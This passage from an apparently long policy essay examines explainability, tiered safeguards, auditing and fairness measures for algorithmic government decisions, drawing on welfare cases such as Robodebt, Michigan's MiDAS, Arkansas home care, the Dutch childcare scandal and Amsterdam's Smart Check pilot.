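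*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues more broadly that discrimination should be easier to prove when algorithms are involved, because human decisions are often opaque even to insiders. This advantage depends on regulating how people design the algorithms and requiring them to keep detailed records. The paper warns that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

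Changing one entry in a file also fails to detect discrimination that works through other facts. If the model isn't given nationality but gives weight to postcodes where many immigrants live, changing the nationality makes no difference. The auditor has to compare results for whole groups instead, which she can do without knowing how the model works. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) points out that she can compare the model's outputs with those of a competing algorithm, although finding out how an opaque algorithm reaches its decisions takes more work.

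Comparing groups can also reveal unjustified gaps in officials' decisions. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for finding such gaps, whether a person or a machine decides. It would flag an employer who favoured one group over similarly qualified people in another, whatever the employer intended. Software therefore has a clear advantage when an auditor wants to rerun a case, but a smaller one when she compares groups.

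Someone also has to think of running the test. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that opacity makes discrimination harder to discover. An applicant who can read a rule may see that it counts against people like her, but she can't see that in a score of 0.83. The ability to rerun cases is a good reason to prefer software to officials. But an auditor can rerun a simple model as easily as a complex one, so this is no reason to prefer a black box to a model that people can follow.

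### One mistake in thousands of files

A caseworker who misunderstands the rule on shared rent gets only her own files wrong. If she decides 180 applications a month and the rule matters in 5% of them, she makes nine mistakes. The same error in software that decides all 4,000 applications produces 200. Her colleagues may also notice that they decide such cases differently, whereas the software repeats the mistake every time, so there is no discrepancy to notice. Citron had this kind of repeated error in mind when she criticised the *Mathews* test.

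A mistake that software repeats is also easier to correct. Once the office finds the mistake, it can fix the software for everyone and rerun the old files to identify the people wronged. Correcting 20 caseworkers takes longer, and their past decisions are harder to reconstruct. Whether software does more harm than the caseworkers depends mainly on how soon somebody notices the mistake.

An overall error rate may not reveal that errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose the model gets 160 of 4,000 applications wrong, which is 4%. If 80 of those mistakes fall on the 200 applicants with irregular pay, the model gets 40% of their applications wrong and only about 2% of everyone else's. The 4% figure would be accurate, but if the office published only that, people with irregular pay couldn't tell that the error rate for their group was much higher.

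Auditors also need to know the right answers, and agencies often don't have them. If the office wrongly refuses a man who never appeals, its records show an ordinary refusal. If a fraud model never selects a certain kind of applicant, the office doesn't learn whether those applicants cheat. Coglianese and Lehr admit that many agencies may lack staff with the expertise to design such systems well, and note that agencies also need expertise to supervise contractors.

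The office could get some of the missing answers by picking 100 refusals at random each month and checking them thoroughly. If 12% of all refusals were wrong, one month's sample would probably put the figure between 6% and 18%, and a year's samples would narrow it to between 10% and 14%. But if 5% of the people refused had irregular pay, only about 60 of the year's 1,200 checks would concern them, so the office would have to check more of their files to learn how often their refusals were wrong. Caseworkers would spend some of the time the model saved on these checks instead of on the queue.

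## Proposals in between: stricter rules for graver decisions, and understanding by courts and auditors

Randomly checking refusals and explaining them both take staff time. That time is easier to justify for rent support than for pothole repairs, so some proposals make the requirement stricter when more is at stake. Others keep a demanding standard of understanding but expect officials, courts, auditors or the public as a whole, rather than each resident, to meet it.

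### Full reasons for a lost benefit, few for a pothole

Vredenburgh limits her right to explanation to serious decisions, and Canada's federal directive on automated decisions sorts systems into levels by their impact. In November 2026 two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UN-Habitat, published similar guidance for cities. MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026) describes a "traffic light" approach, with light safeguards for drafting and transcription and strict ones for systems that affect legal rights, public safety or essential services. The agencies recommend a human rights assessment, an independent review and consultation with the people affected before a city uses AI to allocate housing or manage welfare benefits. According to Gibson's *New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities* (2026),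 the guidance also treats a decision not to use AI as a responsible outcome. U4SSC, the UN initiative behind the guidance, names Málaga, Dubai and Baghdad as the first pilot cities in *Working Group 8 on Guiding Principles and Frameworks for People-Centred Smart Cities*.

The main argument for tiers is that explaining decisions takes staff time. Suppose a proper letter of reasons takes half an hour to write. A city that ends rent support for 100 people a month would spend 50 hours a month on letters. If it also answered 3,000 pothole reports a month this way, it would need another 1,500 hours, or about ten full-time jobs, even though most people who report a pothole just want it filled.

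But tiers settle only the easy part of the dispute, because they apply the restriction to the gravest decisions, where mistakes do the most damage. If a black box makes fewer mistakes about rent support than any model a claimant could follow, the top tier forbids it where its accuracy matters most. Someone who judges government by its results can therefore accept tiers for decisions about potholes and still reject them for decisions about benefits.

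### Which tier a flag belongs in

One way to assign tiers is by subject. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, puts criminal justice, health care, employment, housing and credit in the top tier, education and insurance below them, and advertising at the bottom. Outsiders can then easily check whether an agency has put a system in the right tier. But a subject can cover both grave and trivial decisions. Housing, for example, includes both who gets a flat and when the caretaker visits. Stewart's list also omits government benefits, although he studied court cases about them, so it is unclear whether Mara's rent support counts as housing.

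The other way is to ask what part the system plays in the decision, as the US government does with its "high-impact" label. This works badly for systems that flag people for investigation. The rent office could put its tree model in a low tier because the model only suggests whom to investigate. Yet if 140 of the 200 investigations each month find nothing wrong, 1,680 innocent households a year lose six weeks' rent support. Call screeners in Allegheny County use a score in a similar way, along with their own judgment, to decide whether to send an investigator to a family's home. A benefit model that Amsterdam tried out in 2023 also had a similar role.

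Stewart argues persuasively that an agency that calls a score merely advisory should still have to justify the score if it influenced the official. If it didn't, the agency should explain why it uses the score at all.

A better rule would set the tier by what happens to a person before anyone takes a fresh look at her case. Mara's flag would then belong in the top tier, because her payments stop. The office could move it down by continuing to pay her during the investigation, which would also help her more than a letter would. She would still face the home visit, so the flag would still rank above a decision about a pothole.

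Even minor decisions, such as which potholes to repair first, can add up to a serious disadvantage. If the software ranks repairs partly by the number of complaints, a neighbourhood where few people complain may wait longer every year. Each delay is too minor to move the decision out of the bottom tier, and a letter about one pothole would not reveal the pattern.

### Officials who can explain the choice

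MoveTheNeedle.news' report on the UN guidance also uses road repairs as an example. Software can rank damaged roads from inspection data, but dividing a limited budget involves public priorities too. Officials must therefore be able to assess the software's recommendation and explain their choices. Gibson lists four core rules, which include "meaningful human control" over public decisions but nothing about explanations, so the duty to explain may be less prominent in the guidance itself.

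This standard is weaker than the restriction. An official could explain why she repaired the road by the hospital first without knowing how the model had ranked it, and residents wouldn't need to follow the model either. MoveTheNeedle.news points out that to exercise real control, officials need enough understanding to question the system, enough time to think and the authority to disagree. An official who has to clear 200 flags in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) suggests watching for officials who never overrule the system, or who approve its suggestions faster than they could have read the files.

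The official may also have to explain a choice she didn't make. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI moves officials' discretion between staff, managers and citizens rather than simply reducing it. A caseworker can tell Mara why she accepted the flag, but probably not why the threshold is 0.80, because her manager set it.

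### Pamuk's case against explaining one decision at a time

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk thinks that explanations of individual decisions can make people more dependent on the state. She begins with counterfactual explanations. Suppose the office tells Mara that the tree model would have scored her below 0.80 if she hadn't moved. She now knows how to avoid the flag next time, but she has to take the statement on trust. A dozen other changes might also have worked, and whoever chose to tell her about this one has influenced where she lives.

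The problem is worse when people have too much to lose by ignoring the advice. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to get a child back, such as give up alcohol or move house. They would have to obey without knowing why these steps mattered. A caseworker might make the same demands, but the parents could argue with her, and her reasons would be more likely to make sense to them.

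A counterfactual explanation can also be perfectly clear without showing whether the policy behind the decision is justified. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and revoke the visas of students who appeared to express it. The government could tell a student which phrase had led it to revoke her visa. Other students would learn from this only to avoid the phrase.

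Pamuk's objection has less force against a published points score, because Mara can work out every counterfactual herself. It applies mainly to black boxes, the systems that most need counterfactual explanations.

Pamuk argues that publishing more about the model doesn't solve the problem, because residents then depend on experts to interpret it, and those experts often work for the companies that build such systems. Allegheny County was unusually open about its score. It published its methods and much of its data, and paid for outside evaluations. The system's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its scores, and thought staff had reduced those disparities by distrusting the tool. Pamuk objects that this remained an argument among experts, and that county officials never publicly justified the trade-offs to the families most affected.

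She wants officials to give what she calls a system-level justification. They would have to defend the system's goal, how well the system serves it, and who gains and loses. The rent office would have to say why it investigates 200 people a month, how many of them turn out to be innocent and which groups they come from. Residents could then judge the answers by their own political standards and respond in public hearings, in the press or by protesting.

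Her best example is the algorithm that the British government used to grade school-leavers after cancelling their exams during the pandemic. Almost 40% of pupils got lower grades than they expected, and good pupils at large state schools did worst. Officials explained that they had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep to past averages, so the public could see which choices had caused the unfairness. After protests, the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. Pamuk points out that the algorithm was legal and would have met Lazar's conditions for legitimacy.

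But the example makes her proposal look easier than it is. The pupils all had the same grievance at the same time, and could compare their grades with what they had expected. People whom a benefits office wrongly flags usually don't know about one another. Pamuk accepts that justifications achieve little without an engaged public and some way to punish officials. Her proposal also wouldn't tell Mara why the model flagged her, so she would still need a hearing or a court to find out.

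### When explaining makes government harder to understand

Caputo relies less on public protest than Pamuk does and more on courts, Congress and auditors. He traces the problem to 1887, when Congress created a commission of experts to regulate the railways. Judges and legislators had struggled to work out what a fair freight rate was. The experts were better at it, but the judges and legislators couldn't tell whether the experts had got it right. Caputo calls this the capability-accountability trap. A government needs expertise to deal with complicated problems, but that expertise makes the government harder for anyone else to control.

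He thinks the way out depends on scrutability, of which he distinguishes two kinds:

- Decisional scrutability is whether outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a decision.
- Responsibility scrutability is whether they can tell which official or institution is responsible for it.

An office can have accountability without understandable decisions, or the reverse. A named director can take responsibility for a tree model whose decisions nobody can trace, and an office can publish its 10% income rule without saying who chose it.

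Judges who couldn't assess the experts' conclusions instead checked whether an agency had kept a record, given reasons and answered objections. Each procedural requirement was sensible, but together they made government slower and harder to understand. Caputo gives the example of a recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles, which took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction, although the law asks for a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. Organised groups with good lawyers can cope with this much better than ordinary residents.

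A duty to explain could make explanations less useful to citizens. If courts can overturn decisions because the reasons are incomplete, agencies will write their reasons for judges. Mara might get a 12-page letter that is legally safe but tells her less than two plain sentences would.

Caputo thinks the Supreme Court has tried to escape the trap by simplifying government. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), for example, it ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, which makes it clearer who is responsible. He agrees that government has become too hard to understand, but fears that this remedy loses expertise the country needs. The restriction is open to the same objection, since it also makes government easier to follow by limiting what government can use. Caputo admits that his history is selective. The railway commission, for instance, also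 owed a lot to decades of campaigning by farmers.

### Dossiers, updates and audits

Caputo would let agencies use complex systems if others can audit them. He first proposes a dossier on each AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. It would cover the system's purpose, its training data, its error rates for different groups and the results of attempts to make it fail. It would also record every change, the officials responsible, and whether the people who review the system's output ever disagree with it. The dossier would be longer for a system that recommends refusing disability benefits than for one that sorts the post.

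The dossier would become part of the official record, so people could challenge a decision in court by showing that the testing was poor. That is clearly better than an algorithm register. But the agency would only have to say what explanations the system can give and how reliable they are, not make the system interpretable.

The second device covers updates. Suppose the rent office retrains its tree model. It still flags 200 people a month, but the number with irregular pay rises from 20 to 60. The written rules haven't changed, yet the office now treats people with irregular pay differently. Under Caputo's proposal, an update that materially changes the results, the factors behind them or the groups affected would require new procedure. This addresses Citron's complaint that nobody can comment on a rule that exists only in software. Caputo is less clear about how much procedure he wants.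 At one point he asks for notice and an explanation, which he calls less onerous than the full process for making a rule. Elsewhere he says that a change to the standard the agency actually applies should go through the ordinary process for amending a rule.

Under Caputo's third device, judges would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had kept its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had someone independent verify the work. They would be more suspicious of an agency that hadn't. He prefers this to making agencies explain each result, because an agency can give a convincing explanation even when its system doesn't work.

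However, a model can pass an accurate audit and still be wrong about Mara, since auditors may accept a 4% error rate and her case may be one of the errors. To challenge a forecast that she will cheat, she would need an expert to find a specific flaw in the dossier. Pamuk's worry about dependence applies here too, especially when auditors decide what counts as bias. Caputo's proposal partly addresses this worry by requiring agencies to state the value judgments in their systems, such as which errors they will tolerate.

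The plan also depends on having enough auditors. Caputo proposes audit units inside agencies, outside checks by bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, and central review of the most important systems. He says they would need more technical capacity, and a small town may have nobody who can test a model. He accepts that he would be wrong if the cost of auditing rose as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then only add paperwork. No government has tried the whole scheme, so there is no evidence yet on whether it works.

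### Letting AI explain the government

Caputo's most ambitious claim is that AI can make complicated government easier to understand. An agency could publish a chatbot that explains a proposed rule, answers people's questions about their situations and cites the documents it relies on. Another system could replace the standard refusal letter with one that states which evidence was insufficient and what the claimant would need to win an appeal. Congressional staff could use AI to ask questions about the record behind a rule without reading thousands of pages.

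One objection is that people would then depend on a second system they can't check. New York City, for example, warned users of its MyCity chatbot that answers might be inaccurate, but as MoveTheNeedle.news notes, business owners could spot the mistakes only if they already knew the subject. Caputo himself worries that agencies might design their chatbots to favour their own proposals. He suggests that independent reviewers sample the answers and that agencies check each citation against the record. Even if the citations show that every statement is true, the chatbot may still have left something out.

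He would also make the chatbot's explanations of proposed rules legally non-binding. That is reasonable for someone commenting on a regulation. It would be much harsher in a benefits case, where a claimant who relied on a wrong appeal deadline from the chatbot could lose her benefits. If agencies want people to rely on these systems, they should have to honour the deadlines the systems give.

The seriousness of the objection depends on what the AI is explaining. Suppose the rent rules run to 300 pages and three paragraphs decided Mara's case. An AI that finds and quotes those paragraphs has helped her a great deal, and she or an adviser can check them against the published rules. Vredenburgh's standard, that people can follow a decision with help, would then be easier to meet. But if the tree model decided her case, there are no such paragraphs to find. Caputo accepts that language models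 can invent plausible reasons, and suggests testing the stated reasons against the system's behaviour in similar cases. With AI interpreters, the restriction could therefore allow much more complicated rules, but they don't give anyone a reason to trust an explanation of a black box.

### Evidence instead of explanations

Stewart would let Mara test the model herself. Within 30 days of a harmful decision, she could ask to run altered versions of her file through the same version of the model, up to 50 times. If removing the move lowers her score from 0.83 to 0.76, below the threshold of 0.80, the office would have to justify counting the move against her, though it wouldn't automatically have to reverse its decision. Because she chooses what to change, the office can't steer her towards the counterfactual it prefers, which answers part of Pamuk's objection.

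Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. In the cases that had ended, people who got some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while people without it won 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference to the outcome. Four people got detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

These figures look stronger than they are. Lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and a strong case may itself persuade a judge to order disclosure. Stewart acknowledges this and doesn't claim that access causes people to win. He coded all the cases himself, and his tables give both 11 and 13 as the number of finished cases without access. In borderline cases he also counted people as having access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that are more likely to win anyway.

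The tests have limits too. Mara's file has 150 items, which makes 11,175 possible pairs, so 50 attempts could easily miss two facts that matter only in combination. Most people would also need help deciding what to test. Stewart proposes a standard set of automatic tests, reports in plain language and publicly funded advisers. Because the rent office is looking for fraud, he would require a licensed representative to run the tests for Mara, since direct access might help people learn how to cheat.

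## Welfare: would the restriction have prevented the known harms?

Running altered versions of Mara's file through the model helps her only if the model is at fault. In the best-known welfare scandals, much of the fault lay elsewhere. Some agencies applied a rule that had no legal basis, or a lawful rule that was far too harsh. Others relied on poor data, or kept the same practices after people appealed and won. The restriction would have stopped some of these schemes but not others.

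### Robodebt: simple arithmetic without a legal basis

Australia calculates unemployment benefit each fortnight, based on what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office usually knows only what she earned in a year. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme Australians came to call Robodebt, the government spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported. Anyone who could not explain a gap got a demand for repayment.

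Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and claims a benefit of $550 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. Her employer has reported the job as lasting all year, so the government averages her earnings to $500 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by $200. It concludes that it overpaid her by that amount in each of the 13 fortnights and demands $2,600, although she owes nothing.

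Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement, writes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and money from bank accounts. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

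*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) is the report of an investigation into Robodebt by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government. Before Robodebt, the welfare department found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year and investigated the 20,000 riskiest by hand. Its staff could require employers to provide pay records, and its guidelines allowed averaging only as a last resort. Under the new system, the department expected to carry out 783,000 checks in one year. It stopped asking employers for records and left people to find their own payslips, some six or seven years old.

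Anyone can follow the arithmetic, but few people knew that the department was using it. The first letters asked people to "confirm" their income. One man, a casual security guard, confirmed the yearly figure because it was correct, and got a debt of A$3,777. The debt fell to zero after he gave more detail. A woman who had kept her payslips and a diary of her hours couldn't work out how to enter them online. Her debt fell from A$2,203 to A$332 after a specialist looked at the payslips.

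Glenn told the department to explain averaging in its letters. Two years later, his successor, Manthorpe (2019), found in *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* that the letters sent up to September 2018 still did not explain it. A web page explained that the department would divide people's income equally, but not that this could make a debt too large.

Whether the restriction would have stopped Robodebt depends on how strictly it defines a decision citizens can follow. If it only requires an interpretable model, Robodebt would have passed. The public inquiry described the automation as a set of rigid business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, so a restriction on systems that learn from data would not have covered it. If residents must be able to follow the decision themselves, the department's letters failed,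 but it could have fixed them by adding one sentence saying that it had assumed equal earnings in every fortnight. More people would then have objected, but those who had lost their payslips would still have had to pay.

A stricter version of the restriction would have prevented the harm. The law made each debt depend on earnings in particular fortnights, so to give a proper reason the department had to state what the person earned in them, which it didn't know. The government conceded this in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt with help from a public legal service. Victoria Legal Aid's *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'* (2019) reports that the government had added a penalty and taken her tax refund. SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case* gives the original debt as A$2,754. Recalculation reduced it to A$1.48. According to The Canberra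 Times, the judge's order made clear that the department's evidence could not show that Amato owed the sum it had demanded.

Australian law had therefore required a proper reason all along, and the government had gone ahead without one. In late 2014 government lawyers had warned that averaging might not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging, and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. A tribunal then rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the government kept using it. The people who won those cases had understood the reasoning, but their wins didn't help anyone else.

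Outside scrutiny did not stop the scheme either. Glenn examined the system's rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department held. Beach notes that the public inquiry found deception involving the Department of Social Services behind an Ombudsman's report, so Glenn may not have had all the facts. But he noticed that the department had never estimated how many debts were too high, and he suggested testing a sizeable sample. Comparing a few hundred averaged debts with real payslips would have exposed the problem. This supports judging government by its results, as long as the auditor checks them against data from outside the agency.

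The government is still paying for the robodebt scheme. It settled a class action for A$112 million in 2021, on top of refunding the debts. Documents from the public inquiry then supported a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about it. Under the new settlement of June 2026, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* puts the number of recipients at about 125,000. Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individual ones in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The total cost to the government exceeds A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions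 as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

### Michigan: fraud findings without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and also accused people of fraud. From 2013 to 2015 it let a system called MiDAS decide many fraud cases by itself. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records, and could spread a person's quarterly wages over weeks when she hadn't worked. It then sent her a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used. If she didn't answer in time, MiDAS recorded fraud, and the agency demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000.

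Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). When the state rechecked about 22,000 cases that its automated system, MiDAS, had decided alone, it found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court let claimants seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The state later settled the case for $20 million.

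The restriction might have stopped MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment insurance system, from accusing people of fraud. Fraud requires intent, and the system had no evidence of it, so an honest agency would have had to tell people that it inferred dishonesty from an unanswered questionnaire. But even a clear letter would not have helped people who had stopped using the account it was sent to. Having an official examine each case before accusing anyone would have protected more people.

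A very small audit would also have prevented the harm in Michigan. With 93% of the findings wrong, a supervisor who rechecked 20 of them could have expected to find about 19 mistakes. Michigan therefore supports the case for judging government by its results, but it also shows that an agency may not check its results until someone forces it to.

### Arkansas: a formula that officials could not explain

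The restriction would have done the most good in Arkansas, where a formula cut an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". Nurses there used to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed, using their own judgment. From 2016 they still visited people and asked more than 200 questions, but software used the answers to sort each person into a category with a set number of hours. Some people lost hours even though their condition hadn't improved.

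Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and got access to the formula. It turned out to mishandle diabetes and cerebral palsy, and the cerebral palsy error alone affected hundreds of people. In 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the formula because the state had not given the public proper notice of the rule. The state later replaced the formula with a different assessment.

The formula was complicated and hidden, but it could be traced. If the state had been required to show people which answers determined their hours, the amputee could have objected to the entry about his feet as soon as he got the letter. Others would have needed a lawyer or a doctor to spot the mistake, so Vredenburgh's standard, that people be able to follow a decision with help, fits this case well.

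Publishing the formula and inviting comments, as Citron recommends, might have exposed the same errors without restricting which systems the state could use. Neither public comment nor the restriction would have prevented every cut, because a formula that everyone understands can still give people too few hours.

### The Dutch childcare scandal: a harsh rule behind a risk model

The Dutch government pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance, and the tax authority checks later whether they were entitled to the money. From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but couldn't see why the scores were high.

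The worst harm came from the repayment demands that followed. If a family received 10,000 euros and couldn't prove that it had paid 300 euros of its own share of the costs, the authority could demand the whole 10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

The Pulitzer Center reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty. Journalists, a lawyer and members of parliament exposed the affair, and the government resigned in 2021. It has promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim.

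A restriction on automated decisions would have changed nothing, because officials made the final decisions. If it had also covered the model's flags, the authority could not have used the model, and nationality would have played less part in choosing whom to check. But investigators also targeted parents without the model, and the repayment rule ruined people however the authority had found them, because it left some families owing 10,000 euros over a missing 300.

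Testing for accuracy would not have revealed this harm either. As long as the courts accepted the harsh reading, an auditor would have recorded a demand for 10,000 euros as correct. Pamuk's requirement that officials defend a system's goal and say who loses by it addresses the problem more directly, because the authority would have had to justify the repayment rule in public.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

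Rotterdam also used a learned model to look for welfare fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, found that it was biased against women, parents and people whose first language wasn't Dutch. The city told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often. It no longer uses the model.

Amsterdam set out to avoid such mistakes. Its caseworkers picked out suspicious benefit applications for investigation, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to help it investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications. The city hoped it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

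Smart Check came close to meeting the restriction. It was an explainable boosting machine, a model that scores each input separately and adds up the scores, so people can see how much each input contributed. Its 15 inputs included a person's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnic background. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one official would check the flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

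The city was also unusually open. When Lighthouse Reports asked for its documents and code in January 2023, it complied immediately. It later ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law barred it from sharing.

The city had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so any bias in the caseworkers' judgments could carry over to it. More than half of those cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that what counted as "worth investigating" was partly subjective. An applicant reading how her own score added up would have seen none of this.

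In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications without any consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as other applicants, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

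To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This largely removed the gap between the two groups, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model's bias against full-time parents got worse.

### The pilot and the advice to stop

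Before the pilot, the city consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. The council spoke for the people Smart Check would affect, unlike a citizens' jury, whose members are drawn by lot. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

openresearch.amsterdam gives the council's reasons. Members thought it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of risk. They objected to processing so much personal data to catch a few irregularities, and to the lack of transparency and democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at only about 3%. The city dropped age and some other inputs but continued with the project.

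Seeing the inputs clearly helped the council name the ones it found unfair. But it mainly objected to profiling welfare applicants at all, and making the model readable did not address that objection. Elected city councillors had even less say. They heard about the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin, and nobody asked them to vote on it.

During the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations went up instead of down, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. A threshold set too low could explain the extra investigations, but not the reversed bias.

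The city's own evaluation was more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports worked from counts that the city supplied, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports also says that the model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so there was no direct comparison. It is therefore uncertain how well Smart Check performed, but according to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

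The alderman in charge ended the project in November 2023, and the city council later agreed. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose selections its own test had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told the journalists that her council had always said the existing process was discriminatory too.

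### When one model is both fair and unfair

Even if Smart Check had performed steadily, the city would have had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model, before the city corrected it, imply the following numbers for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 530 | 346 |
| Flagged wrongly | 177 | 137 |
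| Not worth investigating, flagged or not | 403 | 530 |

The model flagged 177 of the 403 non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, or 43.88%, compared with 25.86% of Dutch applicants in the same position. By this measure, which would matter to an innocent non-Dutch applicant, the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants.

An investigator would look at the people the model flagged. The model was wrong about 33.33% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged and 39.60% of the Dutch applicants it flagged. By this measure, it was unfair to Dutch applicants, because a flag was weaker evidence against them.

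Amsterdam chose a third measure, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. That share was 17.68% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% for Dutch ones. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought the investigator's measure put too much weight on efficiency.

Better programming can't remove the conflict. In these data, 597 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating, compared with 470 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. To match the Dutch figures on both of the first two measures, the city could wrongly flag only 104 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, which is 25.86% of the 403 not worth investigating. Those 104 would have to make up 39.60% of the flags, so the city could flag only 263 non-Dutch applicants in all, 159 of them correctly. The model would then flag 27% of the non-Dutch applicants who were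 worth investigating and 44% of the Dutch ones, so it would still treat the two groups differently.

The conflict disappears only if the model makes no mistakes or both groups deserve investigation equally often. Past caseworkers' bias may have caused part of the difference between 597 and 470, since the city relied on staff to judge which applications deserved investigation.

An applicant who can follow every step of her own score still can't tell from it how the model treats her group. People who would judge government by its results can't simply ask for fair results either, because measures of fairness conflict and someone has to choose between them. In Amsterdam, officials made that choice long before the elected councillors heard of the project.

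### Which remedy fits which cause

The cases had several causes, and most had more than one:

| Case | Unlawful or harsh rule | Hidden rule | Bad data or coding | No working appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No legal basis | Letters omitted averaging | Yearly income for a fortnightly test | Rulings helped only those who appealed |
| MiDAS | Silence treated as fraud | Claimants couldn't see the grounds | Wages spread over idle weeks | Notices went unread |
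| Arkansas | No proper public notice | Officials couldn't explain the formula | Illnesses mishandled | Relief came through a lawsuit |
| Dutch childcare | Full repayment for small errors | Risk scores unexplained | Nationality used as a risk factor | Courts backed the rule until 2019 |
| Smart Check | None found | No | Past caseworkers' judgments | Not the reason it ended |

The restriction is most useful against hidden rules, although a duty to explain or to publish the rule often works as well. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended weaker remedies than the restriction: plain-language explanations of automated decisions, a clear path to review, access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms, and a body to audit automated systems. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

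An unlawful rule is a problem for lawyers and courts, whatever software applies it. The Royal Commission wanted cabinet proposals to include any legal advice on whether the law had to change first. It also wanted important tribunal rulings on benefits to reach senior officials and the public, so that one person's successful appeal could help others. These proposals fit Caputo's case for scrutability, because they would let people outside the department see that it was ignoring the law.

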